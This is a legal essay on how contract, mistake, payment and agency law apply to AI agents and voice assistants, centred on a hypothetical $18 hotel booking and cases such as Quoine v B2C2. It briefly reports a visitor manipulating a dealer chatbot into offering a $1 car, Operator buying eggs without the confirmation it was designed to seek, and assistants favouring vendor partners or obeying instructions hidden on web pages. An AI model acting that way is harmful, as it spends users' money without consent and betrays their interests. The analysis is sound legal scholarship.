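UNCITRAL wrote its 2024 Model Law with AI in mind, so it needs less interpretation than UETA. Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions without "the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". UNCITRAL added the word "necessary" so that human supervision alone would not exclude a system from the law. The article covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, which may not. Most language models are non-deterministic in ordinary use.

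Under Article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. The contract can still fail for any of the usual reasons, including another law that restricts automated dealing or a contractual requirement that a human approve the action.

If the parties haven't agreed on a procedure for attribution, Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule doesn't escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise. The drafters intended this to include breach of a binding contract. If the hotel's system later cancelled the guest's room without good reason, the hotel couldn't defend itself just by saying that the system did it.

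It is uncertain whether any state had enacted the Model Law by late 2026. In *From Code to Consent*, a 2026 review of the text, Kern names no enacting state and expects national adoption to take some time. (Kern reports that 86 countries have at least partly followed the 1996 model law on electronic commerce, but that is a different text.) According to a note from May, UNCITRAL (2026) was already drafting a single text to combine the Model Law with its older texts. The note also mentions a 2023 United Arab Emirates law on trading by modern technological means, which predates the Model Law and so can't be an enactment of it. According to Kern, the Emirati law makes a business owner answerable for what the technology does.

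Businesses don't have to wait for legislation. Kern suggests a clause by which two companies apply the Model Law to automated dealings under their supply agreement. Such a clause doesn't help a guest and a hotel that have never dealt with each other.

### Who "uses" the hotel's voice AI?

The hotel, its vendor and the model maker could each claim, or deny, that they use the system. UETA is not precise about who the user is. Its comment on section 9 contrasts the machine with "the person operating or programing the machine", as if the operator and the programmer were the same person. In 1999 they often were, or the programmer worked for the operator. The introduction to UETA is clearer because it refers to binding "the user of the machine". Proskauer also concludes that responsibility seems to fall on users by default.

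The Model Law's phrase "for that purpose" narrows the choice further, to whoever used the system for this particular action, offering a caller a room.

| | Hotel | Vendor | Model maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it uses or supplies the system | To sell rooms | To sell a telephone service to hotels | To sell access to its model |
| What it controls | The instructions and facts it provides | The product's design and settings | The model's general behaviour |
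| What it gains from the booking | The price of the room | A service fee, at most | A usage fee, at most |
| What it offers the caller | A room | Nothing | Nothing |

The hotel's best argument against attribution is its limited control, since the other two companies understand the technology better and can change more of it. But control is only one of the factors in UNCITRAL's guide, and the guide expressly sets aside the question of who operates the system. The other factors support attribution to the hotel. The vendor has no rooms to sell, and a caller who asks for one would not expect to contract with a software company.

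The result would change if the vendor sold the rooms itself. If a travel company bought rooms in bulk and used its own AI to resell them in its own name, its customers' contracts would be with the company.

A harder case is an assistant that favours its vendor's commercial partners, like the one in Riedl and Desai's example that passes over a cheaper offer. The vendor has shaped the purchase and gained from it, but the user asked for the item and will receive it, and the seller has good reason to regard the user as the buyer. Article 7 would probably attribute the purchase to the user. The article doesn't affect any claim the user may have against the vendor for how it designed or ran the assistant. The case for holding the user to the deal is weaker if the seller knew the assistant was working against the user's interests.

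### What if nobody intended these terms?

The main objection to the instrument view is that it relies on an intention nobody had. The owner of a vending machine chooses the price of each drink, and a manufacturer whose computer orders parts has at least chosen the rule for ordering them. But nobody at the hotel chose $18 or any rule that produces it.

Under the comment on section 14 of UETA, the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. Proskauer finds two weaknesses in this reasoning. It presumes that the programmer and the user want roughly the same thing, which may be untrue if a developer has built a tool to favour its own partners. It also ignores the possibility that an AI system might one day be autonomous enough for some of its actions to reflect an intent of its own. UNCITRAL's working group considered listing factors to help courts determine a party's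 state of mind, such as how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. It dropped the idea because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much, and left the matter to judges.

Kern reports a more general reply, which is the prevailing opinion in Germany. A business that puts an AI system into operation shows a general intention to make contracts through it, and this intention covers whatever the system does. If a statement looks to the counterparty like the business's binding declaration, the business is bound by it.

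This is partly a fiction, because the hotel intended to sell rooms only at its own rates. But the objective theory already accepts a good deal of fiction. Proskauer imagines a user who asks an AI tool to book a hotel in New York City for a conference in lower Manhattan. To save money, the tool books a room in Queens. The user never intended to stay in Queens, but the hotel there received a normal booking and could not have known about the conference. Few people would think the user should be able to disown the booking, and the answer would be the same if a human assistant had made it.

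Binding the deployer also makes practical sense. If deployers could disown any terms they hadn't specifically intended, they could keep the good deals their systems made and reject the bad ones. Counterparties would then need a human to confirm every deal, which would defeat the purpose of automation. Unlike the counterparty, the deployer chooses whether to use the system and can limit what it offers.

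These arguments justify starting from the deployer's responsibility, but not enforcing every sentence a chatbot produces. The words must still look to a reasonable person like a serious commitment by the deployer, which helps explain why the user in Hangzhou could not collect the 100,000 yuan a chatbot had promised him. Even a serious-looking offer may contain an obvious error, and section 10 of UETA and the optional Article 8 of the Model Law provide separately for mistakes or unexpected results.

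### When both sides use AI

In an example from UETA's drafters, a car manufacturer's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and processes the shipment. Each company acts through its own electronic agent, and the contract is between the companies. The hotel booking has the same structure, except that both systems can go beyond limits a person set in advance.

Under section 9, the offer of a room at $18 with free cancellation is the hotel's act, and the acceptance is the guest's. Under section 14, it doesn't matter that neither of them knew what messages their systems had exchanged. The guest and the hotel therefore probably have a contract. Neither the AI systems nor the companies that supplied them are parties to it. The Model Law would lead to the same conclusion.

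The objective theory is awkward to apply here because no human heard the offer. A court would presumably ask what a reasonable person in the guest's position would have understood from the words. That person would have understood that the hotel was offering a room she could cancel free of charge. Many hotels offer this, so the promise would not have seemed strange.

The hotel might reply that its website lists the room as non-refundable. If nobody mentioned this on the call, the rule resembles the conditions inside Thornton's car park, and on Lord Denning's reasoning a confirmation email sent after the acceptance would come too late to add it. The hotel has a stronger case if the assistant read the website before calling. A court would then have to decide whether the guest had notice of the rule from a page that the software processed but she never saw. Section 14 doesn't settle this, because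 it leaves the terms to general contract law.

The price is harder for the guest to defend than the promise of free cancellation. A reasonable person might well suspect that a hotel offering a $180 room for $18 had made an error, but would have no reason to doubt the free cancellation. However, if the hotel can undo the whole booking because of the price, the guest loses the right to cancel along with the room.

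## Who bears the loss when an AI agent strikes a bad deal by mistake?

In early 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and it bought a dozen without asking him. According to his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then moved to the delivery service Instacart, chose a dozen for $13.19 and paid with a credit card Fowler had saved there. A tip and four fees brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. OpenAI, which had designed Operator to ask users before buying anything, admitted that its safeguards had failed.

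A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot in Watsonville, California, made a much worse deal in December 2023. A visitor to the dealer's website told the chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Tahoe for $1, and the chatbot agreed. He posted the conversation online, but the dealer never sold him the car.

Under UETA, the order for eggs probably counts as Fowler's own act, and the chatbot's answer as the dealer's. But the law of mistake mostly depends on what the other side knew. Instacart received an order that looked normal, while the visitor to the dealer's website knew that nobody sells a new car for $1.

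### When does a mistake undo a deal?

A unilateral mistake is an error by only one side of a contract. It usually doesn't release the person who made it, so a café owner who orders too many eggs still has to pay for them. The main exception is when the counterparty knows about the error and accepts the offer anyway, which judges call "snapping up" the offer. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, the sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The judge held that the buyer could not reasonably have believed the sellers meant the offer, given the earlier negotiations and the custom of the trade.

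The error must normally concern a term of the contract, such as the price, and not just a reason for making it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The farmer could hold him to the sale even if he knew the trainer believed this, but not if he knew the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats.

American law is a little more generous to the mistaken party. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* summarises the rule in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential statement of US contract law. A party can escape a contract if its mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract and had a material effect that harms it, and if it does not bear the risk of the mistake. The other party must also have known of the mistake or had reason to know, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (extremely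 unfair).

The dealer would win easily under any of these rules, and might not need them, since a reasonable person would not take the $1 offer seriously. Fowler would probably lose against the seller of the eggs, because nothing about his order suggested a mistake, and $31 for delivered eggs is expensive but hardly unconscionable.

Stern and Greenwood ask whether people accept the risk of an AI agent's mistakes simply by using one, since everybody knows that such agents make them. If courts held that they do, a deployer could never rely on mistake, even against someone who had noticed the error. That seems too harsh, because people who type prices by hand also know that they sometimes mistype them, and courts still protect them from customers who try to exploit the error.

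### Trades at 250 times the market price

The loss is harder to assign when software acts on both sides and nobody notices the error until the deal is done. The best-known judgment on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran an online cryptocurrency exchange. It also made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, continually offering to buy and sell so that other users could trade. Its program placed these orders using prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading company, was a smaller market-maker there. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading program, which calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, the program used a price that Boonen had entered in advance, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price at the time was about 0.04 bitcoin.

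The fallback price took effect through a chain of events that nobody planned:

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
2. Over the next six days, the supply of existing orders ran down.
3. On April 19, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.
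4. B2C2's program, which no longer had enough orders to work from, was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin. The exchange matched its offers with the two customers' orders.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's user agreement said that a completed order was irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers who bought the ether had done so by mistake.

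Four of the five judges rejected this defence. They accepted that the customers had expected to buy near the market price. But both sides' programs had worked as programmed, so the judges found no mistake about the terms. The customers' only mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The judges compared Quoine's failure to a third party's false statement to a buyer, which doesn't affect the sale if the seller knew nothing about it.

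The majority then considered what would follow if this had been the right kind of mistake. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. If that were enough to defeat the defence, any company could escape the rule against snapping up by trading through software. The majority therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. The majority also counted anything that he or the people running the program learned before the trades, since they might have discovered the error and let the program continue.

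Some academics had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority replied that he only has to foresee the type of mistake, not the details. But Boonen had not foreseen even the type. He had added the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in very unusual conditions, and he thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The trial judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim, with damages to be decided later.

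Lord Mance disagreed. He accepted that the mistake was not about a term, but he would have let Quoine undo the trades under equity, a more flexible body of rules that judges developed to prevent unfair results. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Boonen had reacted as such a trader would, emailing Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had immediately recognised as an error.

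The majority found this hindsight artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not reserved a right to review the results. Traders also need to know that a completed trade is final. B2C2's program had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Lord Mance replied that a court applying equity can refuse to undo a trade if the reversal would harm innocent people further along the chain. Quoine had not been asked to answer such an objection.

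Lord Mance's view gives the more sensible result, because B2C2 made a large profit from a fault that produced prices no trader could have thought were real. But Quoine caused the fault and wrote the rule that made trades irreversible, so the majority's decision seems less unfair to Quoine than too generous to B2C2.

### Whose knowledge counts if nobody chose the price?

The majority expressly tied its test to deterministic programs such as B2C2's, where it made sense to ask Boonen why he had entered the number 10. That question can't be asked about the $18 that the hotel's voice AI quoted to the guest's assistant, because nobody entered that figure. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

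In the hotel booking, the hotel made the mistake, so a court would ask whether the guest's side knew about it. The programmers who built her assistant had probably never heard of this hotel, and she was not on the call. If a court applied the majority's test literally, the hotel would almost always lose, even if the assistant had just read the normal price of $180 on the hotel's website. People who use AI agents would then have the same immunity that the majority wanted to deny to companies that use trading programs.

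Determinism isn't a very good dividing line either. Engineers can set up many language models to give the same answer each time, but that doesn't mean anyone knows the answer beforehand. The important fact in *Quoine* was that a person had chosen the price and could explain the choice in court.

A court could adapt the majority's test by looking at the deployer's instructions. If the guest had told her assistant to search for pricing errors and book them before anyone noticed, her plan to exploit mistakes would be as clear as a programmer's. But most users give no such instruction. The court could also examine the assistant's records to find out which prices it had processed, but it would then have to decide whether to treat the guest as knowing those prices.

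Lord Mance's test avoids these problems because it depends on what a reasonable person would have thought about the deal. It works the same way whether a programmer entered the price or a language model produced it. Its main drawback is uncertainty about less extreme prices, where reasonable people might disagree. For AI agents, that drawback seems worth accepting, although the test comes from a dissent and doesn't bind any court.

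### Does UETA protect a user from her own assistant?

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel the effect of an error they made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", but only if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also notify the other side promptly on learning of the error, must take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and must not have used or benefited from it.

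The drafters had in mind a person who makes a mistake while using a company's automated system. In one of their examples, a buyer types 1,000 instead of 100 and sends the order before noticing. A human salesperson might have questioned the number, but a machine may ship the goods before the buyer can correct it. The rule encourages companies to add a safeguard such as a confirmation screen. A company that adds one can hold the buyer to the order unless another rule helps the buyer.

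Several writers read section 10 more broadly, as also protecting users from their own AI agents. Stern and Greenwood imagine a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They argue that the customer can reverse the purchase if the assistant provided no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* likewise suggests that individuals may reverse an AI agent's transactions if they had no such opportunity.

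The best argument for this reading is that UETA treats an electronic agent's acts as its user's own. If the order for 100 mugs is the customer's, perhaps the error in it is hers too. She would have made it while dealing with the shop's automated checkout, which is another person's electronic agent.

But the drafters rejected this reasoning in their official comment, where they wrote that the rule covers only errors made by individuals. An error by an electronic agent is a "system error", which falls under the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it. The broader reading would also, oddly, make the shop take back the mugs because an assistant it didn't choose had failed to check with its own user.

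The wording varies by state. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* keeps the standard phrase, an error "made by the individual", while the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* refers only to "an error made in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". An assistant's error could fit Nevada's wording more easily, so a user has a better argument there than in most states.

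She might still lose there. Most online shops show a summary of the order before taking payment, and her assistant would have clicked through it. A court would have to decide whether showing the summary only to the software gave her an opportunity to correct the mistake. She would also have to return the goods unused, so the rule wouldn't help if she had eaten the eggs.

This uncertainty gives vendors good reason to ask for users' approval before each purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that vendors also use alerts, spending limits and records of what an agent did. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, OpenAI says the agent in ChatGPT asks for permission before making a purchase. A confirmation step protects users better than section 10 does if it works, but Operator's confirmation step did not work.

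According to a newsletter by the company TinyFish, a working group sent UETA's drafters a memorandum in 1999 that proposed treating an electronic agent's operations as the user's acts, but keeping defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". UETA contains no express defence for unpredictable operation. Under Section 10, the law of mistake governs most such problems, and the parties can't contract out of that rule.

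A defence based only on unpredictable operation would be too broad for today's AI agents, because deployers can rarely predict exactly what a language model will output. A workable defence must also depend on whether the other party had reason to suspect an error.

### An $18 room and a $150 room

UNCITRAL included such a defence in Article 8 of its Model Law, which is optional for states that adopt the rest. Its starting point is that anyone who uses an automated system in business bears the risk of what it does. Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on the system's action if two conditions are both met:

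- **The action was unexpected.** The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- **The other party should have realised this.** The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user of the system did not expect it.

The $18 room probably meets the first condition, because the hotel charges $180 and would never knowingly have sold the room for a tenth of that. The guest could object that every business knows AI systems make errors, so the hotel should have expected one. But if this general awareness were enough, Article 8 would be useless for the systems it was mainly written for. Under UNCITRAL's guide, the particular action is assessed in light of the type of transaction and the customs of the trade, and technical information about a system may not be decisive if the user can't easily understand it.

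The second condition is met if a reasonable person in the guest's position would have known that the hotel didn't expect to charge $18. Most people would at least suspect an error, especially if they had seen the usual price. The guest could say that she knew nothing about the quote until after the booking, but the guide's test is what a reasonable person in the same situation would be expected to know, so her ignorance isn't a complete answer. She probably can't insist on the room at $18.

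Now suppose the hotel's AI had quoted $150. The hotel might still satisfy the first condition if it had instructed the system never to offer discounts. But the second condition fails because hotels often reduce their prices by $30, so the quote would not suggest an error. The guest gets the room for $150, and the hotel loses $30. The outcomes differ because only the lower price gave the guest reason to suspect a mistake, even though the system may have violated its instructions in the same way both times.

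The same reasoning applies to the promise of free cancellation. According to UNCITRAL's guide, a party can use Article 8 against a particular term as well as a whole contract. A guest who booked at $180 could probably keep the right to cancel free of charge, but one who booked at $18 would probably lose both that right and the room.

Article 8 is closer to Lord Mance's test than to the majority's in *Quoine*, because it doesn't depend on finding a programmer who foresaw the mistake. It might not have helped Quoine, though, because parties can agree to exclude it, and B2C2 could have argued that the parties had done so by accepting that trades were irreversible.

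### Can companies agree on a different rule?

Two businesses that often deal through AI can agree in advance who bears the loss from a surprising result. The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that proposes improvements to European law, is drafting contract terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL. The institute has not yet approved the draft of May 28, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026).

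The draft makes each company responsible for the actions of the system it uses, but offers ways to limit this responsibility. The companies can choose among three definitions of an unexpected outcome: an action outside the purposes or limits in their contract, one that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that departs from the settings the system's user chose.

They can also choose what happens after such an outcome:

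- The company that used the system is automatically free of the deal.
- It can object promptly, after which both companies review the action and may agree to release it.
- It is free of the deal and must promptly say so, but it can choose to accept the deal instead.
- It is free of the deal only if it promptly gives notice. Otherwise it remains bound.

None of these four options requires the other company to have known about the error or had reason to suspect it. Suppose the hotel has such an agreement with a travel agency, and the hotel's system quotes the agency $150 despite an instruction to charge $180. If the agreement uses the definition based on the hotel's settings and the automatic release, the hotel is not bound, although it would be under Article 8.

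| Test | Quote of $18 | Quote of $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in *Quoine*, if courts extended it to AI agents | Hotel probably bound | Hotel bound |
| Lord Mance in *Quoine* | Hotel can probably withdraw | Hotel bound |
| Article 8 of the Model Law | Hotel can probably withdraw | Hotel bound |
| ELI draft, with the hotel's settings as the standard and automatic release | Hotel not bound | Hotel not bound |

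The ELI draft can therefore move the loss from the company whose system made the error to a company that did nothing wrong. This is acceptable if both have agreed to it and each is equally likely to benefit. It would be unfair in a contract that a large platform imposes on small suppliers. The third option is flawed even between equals, because a company could wait to see whether the market moved in its favour before deciding whether to accept the deal. The duty to give prompt notice limits this advantage but doesn't remove it.

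In 2025 the institute adopted a separate set of rules for consumers, the *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. They are a model for future legislation and have no legal force of their own. According to Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, they cover the effects of contracting through a digital assistant and the contract under which the consumer gets the assistant.

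The contract with the vendor matters most to someone in Fowler's position. The shop did nothing wrong, so he has a better complaint against the vendor, whose agent bought the eggs. Vendors often try to exclude such claims in their terms, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might refuse to enforce a clause that puts all responsibility on the user. A vendor that pays may not be able to recover the money from the model maker. Stern and Greenwood found that many model makers' terms place much of the liability on the companies that build shopping agents with their models.

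### Would the bank have to refund the purchase?

A user who can't undo a purchase might ask her bank to reverse the payment. In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card payments. For example, a consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft usually loses no more than $50.

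Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent isn't one. If a user's AI assistant mistakenly buys 100 mugs with her debit card, the bank can argue that no other person was involved and that she made the payment herself, using a tool that worked badly.

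She could reply that the vendor made the payment, since its software operated the checkout and a company is a person. But a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave whoever made it the card or other means of access to her account. The regulation's official commentary applies this exception even when the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, as when a relative borrows a debit card to buy groceries and also buys a television. The consumer is liable for everything the relative spends until she tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission.

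So the user probably loses on either view. If the mugs arrived and she kept them, the bank could also argue that she had received a benefit.

She would have a much better case if a criminal had taken control of the assistant, perhaps by hiding instructions on a web page that it read. The criminal is a person, had no authority, and never received the card from her. This is essentially theft, so the bank would have a weak defense if it argued that her own assistant sent the payment.

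Regulation E would not cover Fowler's eggs, because the card he had saved was a credit card. Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which also treats a use as unauthorised only if it was by a "person" other than the cardholder who had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Fowler had wanted only a price, so he could say that he never authorised a purchase. But he had logged Operator in to an account with a saved card, and the eggs were delivered to his address.

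## Is an AI agent an agent in the legal sense?

The rules on card payments depend partly on whether somebody had authority to pay. Authority comes from agency law, which covers people who act for others, such as lawyers, brokers and company staff. If Geoffrey Fowler had asked a human assistant for the price of eggs and the assistant had bought a dozen for $31, Fowler could have refused to reimburse the assistant. Operator had no money of its own, so Fowler could complain only to OpenAI.

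Software sold as an "agent" is not a legal agent under US law, but the company that sells it can be one. A federal court in California has allowed a job applicant to sue a software vendor as the agent of the employers that used its product.

### The definition

The usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that judges often follow although it isn't a statute. Section 1.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which one side must put the other's interests first. It arises when two persons both assent to an arrangement in which one of them, the agent, will act for the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The two don't need a contract, so a neighbour who agrees to sell someone's bicycle as a favour can be a legal agent.

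| Element | Human assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two persons | Yes | No, only the user is a person |
| The principal's assent | Yes | Yes, the user gives it a task |
| The agent's assent | Yes | No |
| Action on the principal's behalf | Yes | Usually, but the vendor may have other aims |
| The principal's control | Yes, though never complete | Yes, though the vendor has some too |

In Section 1.04, "person" means a legal person, and the official comment expressly excludes software: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." "Instrumentality" here means "instrument".

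Intelligence alone would not change this. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* describes the notes to this section, which compare software with animals. The notes accept that a cat stalking a bird has a purpose of its own, but an animal is still not a person. One case they cite treats a dog as a robber's weapon, and another holds that nobody can sue a dog.

The words "at present" leave room for a different rule later. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the comment relies on a single article from 2000, which described a computer as simply responding to its programming. Kolt considers such descriptions out of date. But the article also argued that a program owes no duties and that nobody can sue it. Better models haven't changed either fact, and a legislature would have to do so.

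A less obvious problem is that an AI agent can't assent to act for its user. A chatbot will readily reply "I'll book that for you", and contract law usually goes by outward words, but those words can't commit the software to anything because it can't owe a duty. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, conclude that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a human. The agent's consent arguably matters little in a dispute between a user and a seller, where the only question is whether the user authorised the deal. But consent is also the basis of everything the agent owes the principal, so without it a court could apply the rules on authority but not those on the agent's duties.

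An AI agent's unpredictability does not rule it out as an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement's comment on control, which Kolt quotes, states that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

### What may the agent do?

A legal agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to do it. Instructions never cover everything, so actual authority includes implied authority to take reasonable steps towards the principal's goal.

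Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant chooses FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The boss never mentioned price and the job was urgent, so the assistant probably had implied authority, and the boss must repay the $150. In their earlier paper, the boss sets a $100 spending limit, and an assistant who spends $150 may have to bear the extra $50.

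Authority therefore divides losses between the principal and the agent, and gives the agent a reason to stay within the instructions. Software can't pay the $50, so the user bears the loss unless she has a claim against the vendor.

The test is also awkward to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and Kolt notes that finding out what an AI agent "believes" is difficult and controversial. A court could ask instead what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instruction. Desai and Riedl mention an AI agent that is supposed to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake but buys a plane ticket to Japan. No sensible assistant would read the request that way, which might help a user show that the vendor sold a bad product.

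Other instructions are much harder to interpret. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which website to use, what to sell or how to find customers. A human agent would have to infer what the principal wanted and sometimes ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. But every question takes up the user's time, and the user delegated the job to save time.

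### Would apparent authority add anything?

A human agent who lacks actual authority can still bind the principal through apparent authority. The counterparty must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and the belief must come from something the principal said or did. Riedl and Desai give the example of a company that makes someone its vice president of operations, with a matching business card and email signature. A supplier may be able to hold the company to a large contract that the vice president had no permission to sign, because the company created the appearance of authority.

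Applying apparent authority to AI agents would mostly duplicate the rule that a tool's acts are its user's. Suppose the hotel had privately instructed its voice AI never to promise free cancellation. Under UETA, the promise would still be the hotel's own act, so the guest wouldn't have to show that the AI had any authority. Apparent authority would lead to the same result but require more proof. The hotel put the AI on its telephone line, and callers reasonably assume that whatever answers can tell them the cancellation terms.

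The doctrine might be more useful to the hotel, as a limit on which of the AI's promises bind it. If the voice AI begins every call with a notice that only staff can approve free cancellation, and then promises it anyway, a caller who heard the notice couldn't reasonably believe that the AI had this power. But the hotel doesn't need agency law to make this argument. Under the objective theory of contract, the outcome already depends on what a reasonable caller would have understood, and the law of mistake protects the hotel from a caller who knew that something had gone wrong. It is hard to think of an ordinary case in which the two approaches lead to different results.

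Apparent authority matters for the people who use the software. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use AI agents without approval. If a clerk connects an unapproved purchasing agent to the company's account, a court has to decide whether the company or the clerk was using it. Because the clerk is a person, the supplier can make the ordinary argument that the company had given the clerk apparent authority to buy.

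### Ratification

A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act after the event, which lawyers call ratification. The act then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. A principal can ratify in words or by conduct, but generally has to know the important facts and must accept the whole transaction. For example, an art collector who learns that an assistant overspent at an auction may ratify the purchase by keeping the painting.

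If Operator had been a legal agent without authority to buy, Fowler could have ratified the purchase by eating the eggs. Under UETA, he probably has nothing to ratify, because the order was already his own act when Operator placed it.

If ratification extended to software, users could keep the good deals and reject the rest, a problem the tool rule avoids. A seller who deals with a human agent has some protection against this. Riedl and Desai explain that an agent implicitly guarantees that they have authority, so the seller can sue the agent for the loss if the principal rejects the deal. A guarantee from software is worthless, so the seller would have no claim unless the vendor backed the guarantee.

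### The $25 that the user never misses

A legal agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. In matters connected with the relationship, the agent must not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000. The agent can't bill the principal for the full $10,000 and keep the difference. Because of this duty, the principal doesn't have to anticipate and forbid every possible trick.

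Their shopping example shows why authority isn't enough. The user told the assistant to spend less than $500, and it followed that instruction exactly when it chose its vendor's partner at $450 over a $425 offer. A human buyer who did the same in return for a commission would have breached the duty of loyalty, and might have to give up the commission and their pay. The software received no commission, but the vendor may well have, and the user doesn't know that she has anything to complain about.

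A vendor can easily produce this result. It typically adds hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, to whatever the user types, and these can include a list of preferred sellers. Riedl and Desai point to OpenAI's February 2025 rules for model behaviour, which ranked the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. This order can, for example, stop users from overriding safety rules, but it also lets a vendor put its own interests ahead of the user's.

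The conflict doesn't have to involve money. In another version of the example, the assistant picks the more expensive of two identical record players because its seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, which matches values the model learned in training. Some users would be pleased, but the assistant makes this choice without consulting the user. In Kolt's examples, an AI agent might use what it learns about a user for personalised marketing or to train new models.

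Since the software can't owe loyalty, somebody has to build loyalty into it. Kolt suggests a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions served the user. But, as Kolt acknowledges elsewhere, a model's account of its own reasoning may not match how it reached the decision. A record of the offers the agent found would be better evidence. If the $425 offer appears in that record, the vendor has to explain the agent's choice.

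### Who is behind the call?

A seller who deals with an agent wants to know who will pay. If the agent names the principal and has authority, the contract is between the seller and the principal, and the agent is not a party to it. If the agent doesn't say who the principal is, or conceals that there is one, the agent becomes a party as well, and the seller can demand payment from either. The risk of having to pay gives human agents a good reason to disclose whom they are acting for.

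Suppose the guest's assistant had told the hotel it was calling for a guest but hadn't named her. A human caller who did this could be personally liable for the price of the room. The assistant can't be liable, so the hotel has to find the guest. The booking still binds her, but it is hard to enforce a claim against an unknown person. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables for resale. If nobody turns up, the restaurant may be unable to find out whom to charge.

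They expect ordinary payment systems to prevent most such problems, because an online shop can refuse any order without a card or a verified account. In their 2026 article they go further and argue that technical controls can be stronger than the threat of a lawsuit. An employee can ignore a rule and hope not to get caught, but nobody can submit an order form that has a compulsory field left blank.

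This is convincing for online purchases, but less so for telephone calls and negotiations, where an AI agent can make promises long before anyone asks for a payment card.

### Should courts borrow agency law anyway?

Kolt reports an apparent consensus that software can't be a legal agent under current common law. The dispute is over whether courts should treat it like one.

The best argument for applying agency law to AI agents is that it was made for intermediaries who use judgment, unlike the law of tools, which covers things like vending machines that don't interpret instructions. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, observes that agents under agency law are expected to have intelligence and discretion, and sometimes to do the opposite of what they were told. Chopra and White, in a 2011 book on autonomous artificial agents, argue that existing legal theory can accommodate such systems. According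 to Kolt, they suggested treating the systems as "constructive agents", which are agents for legal purposes despite lacking some elements of the definition. Kolt also cites their book for a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law becomes stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

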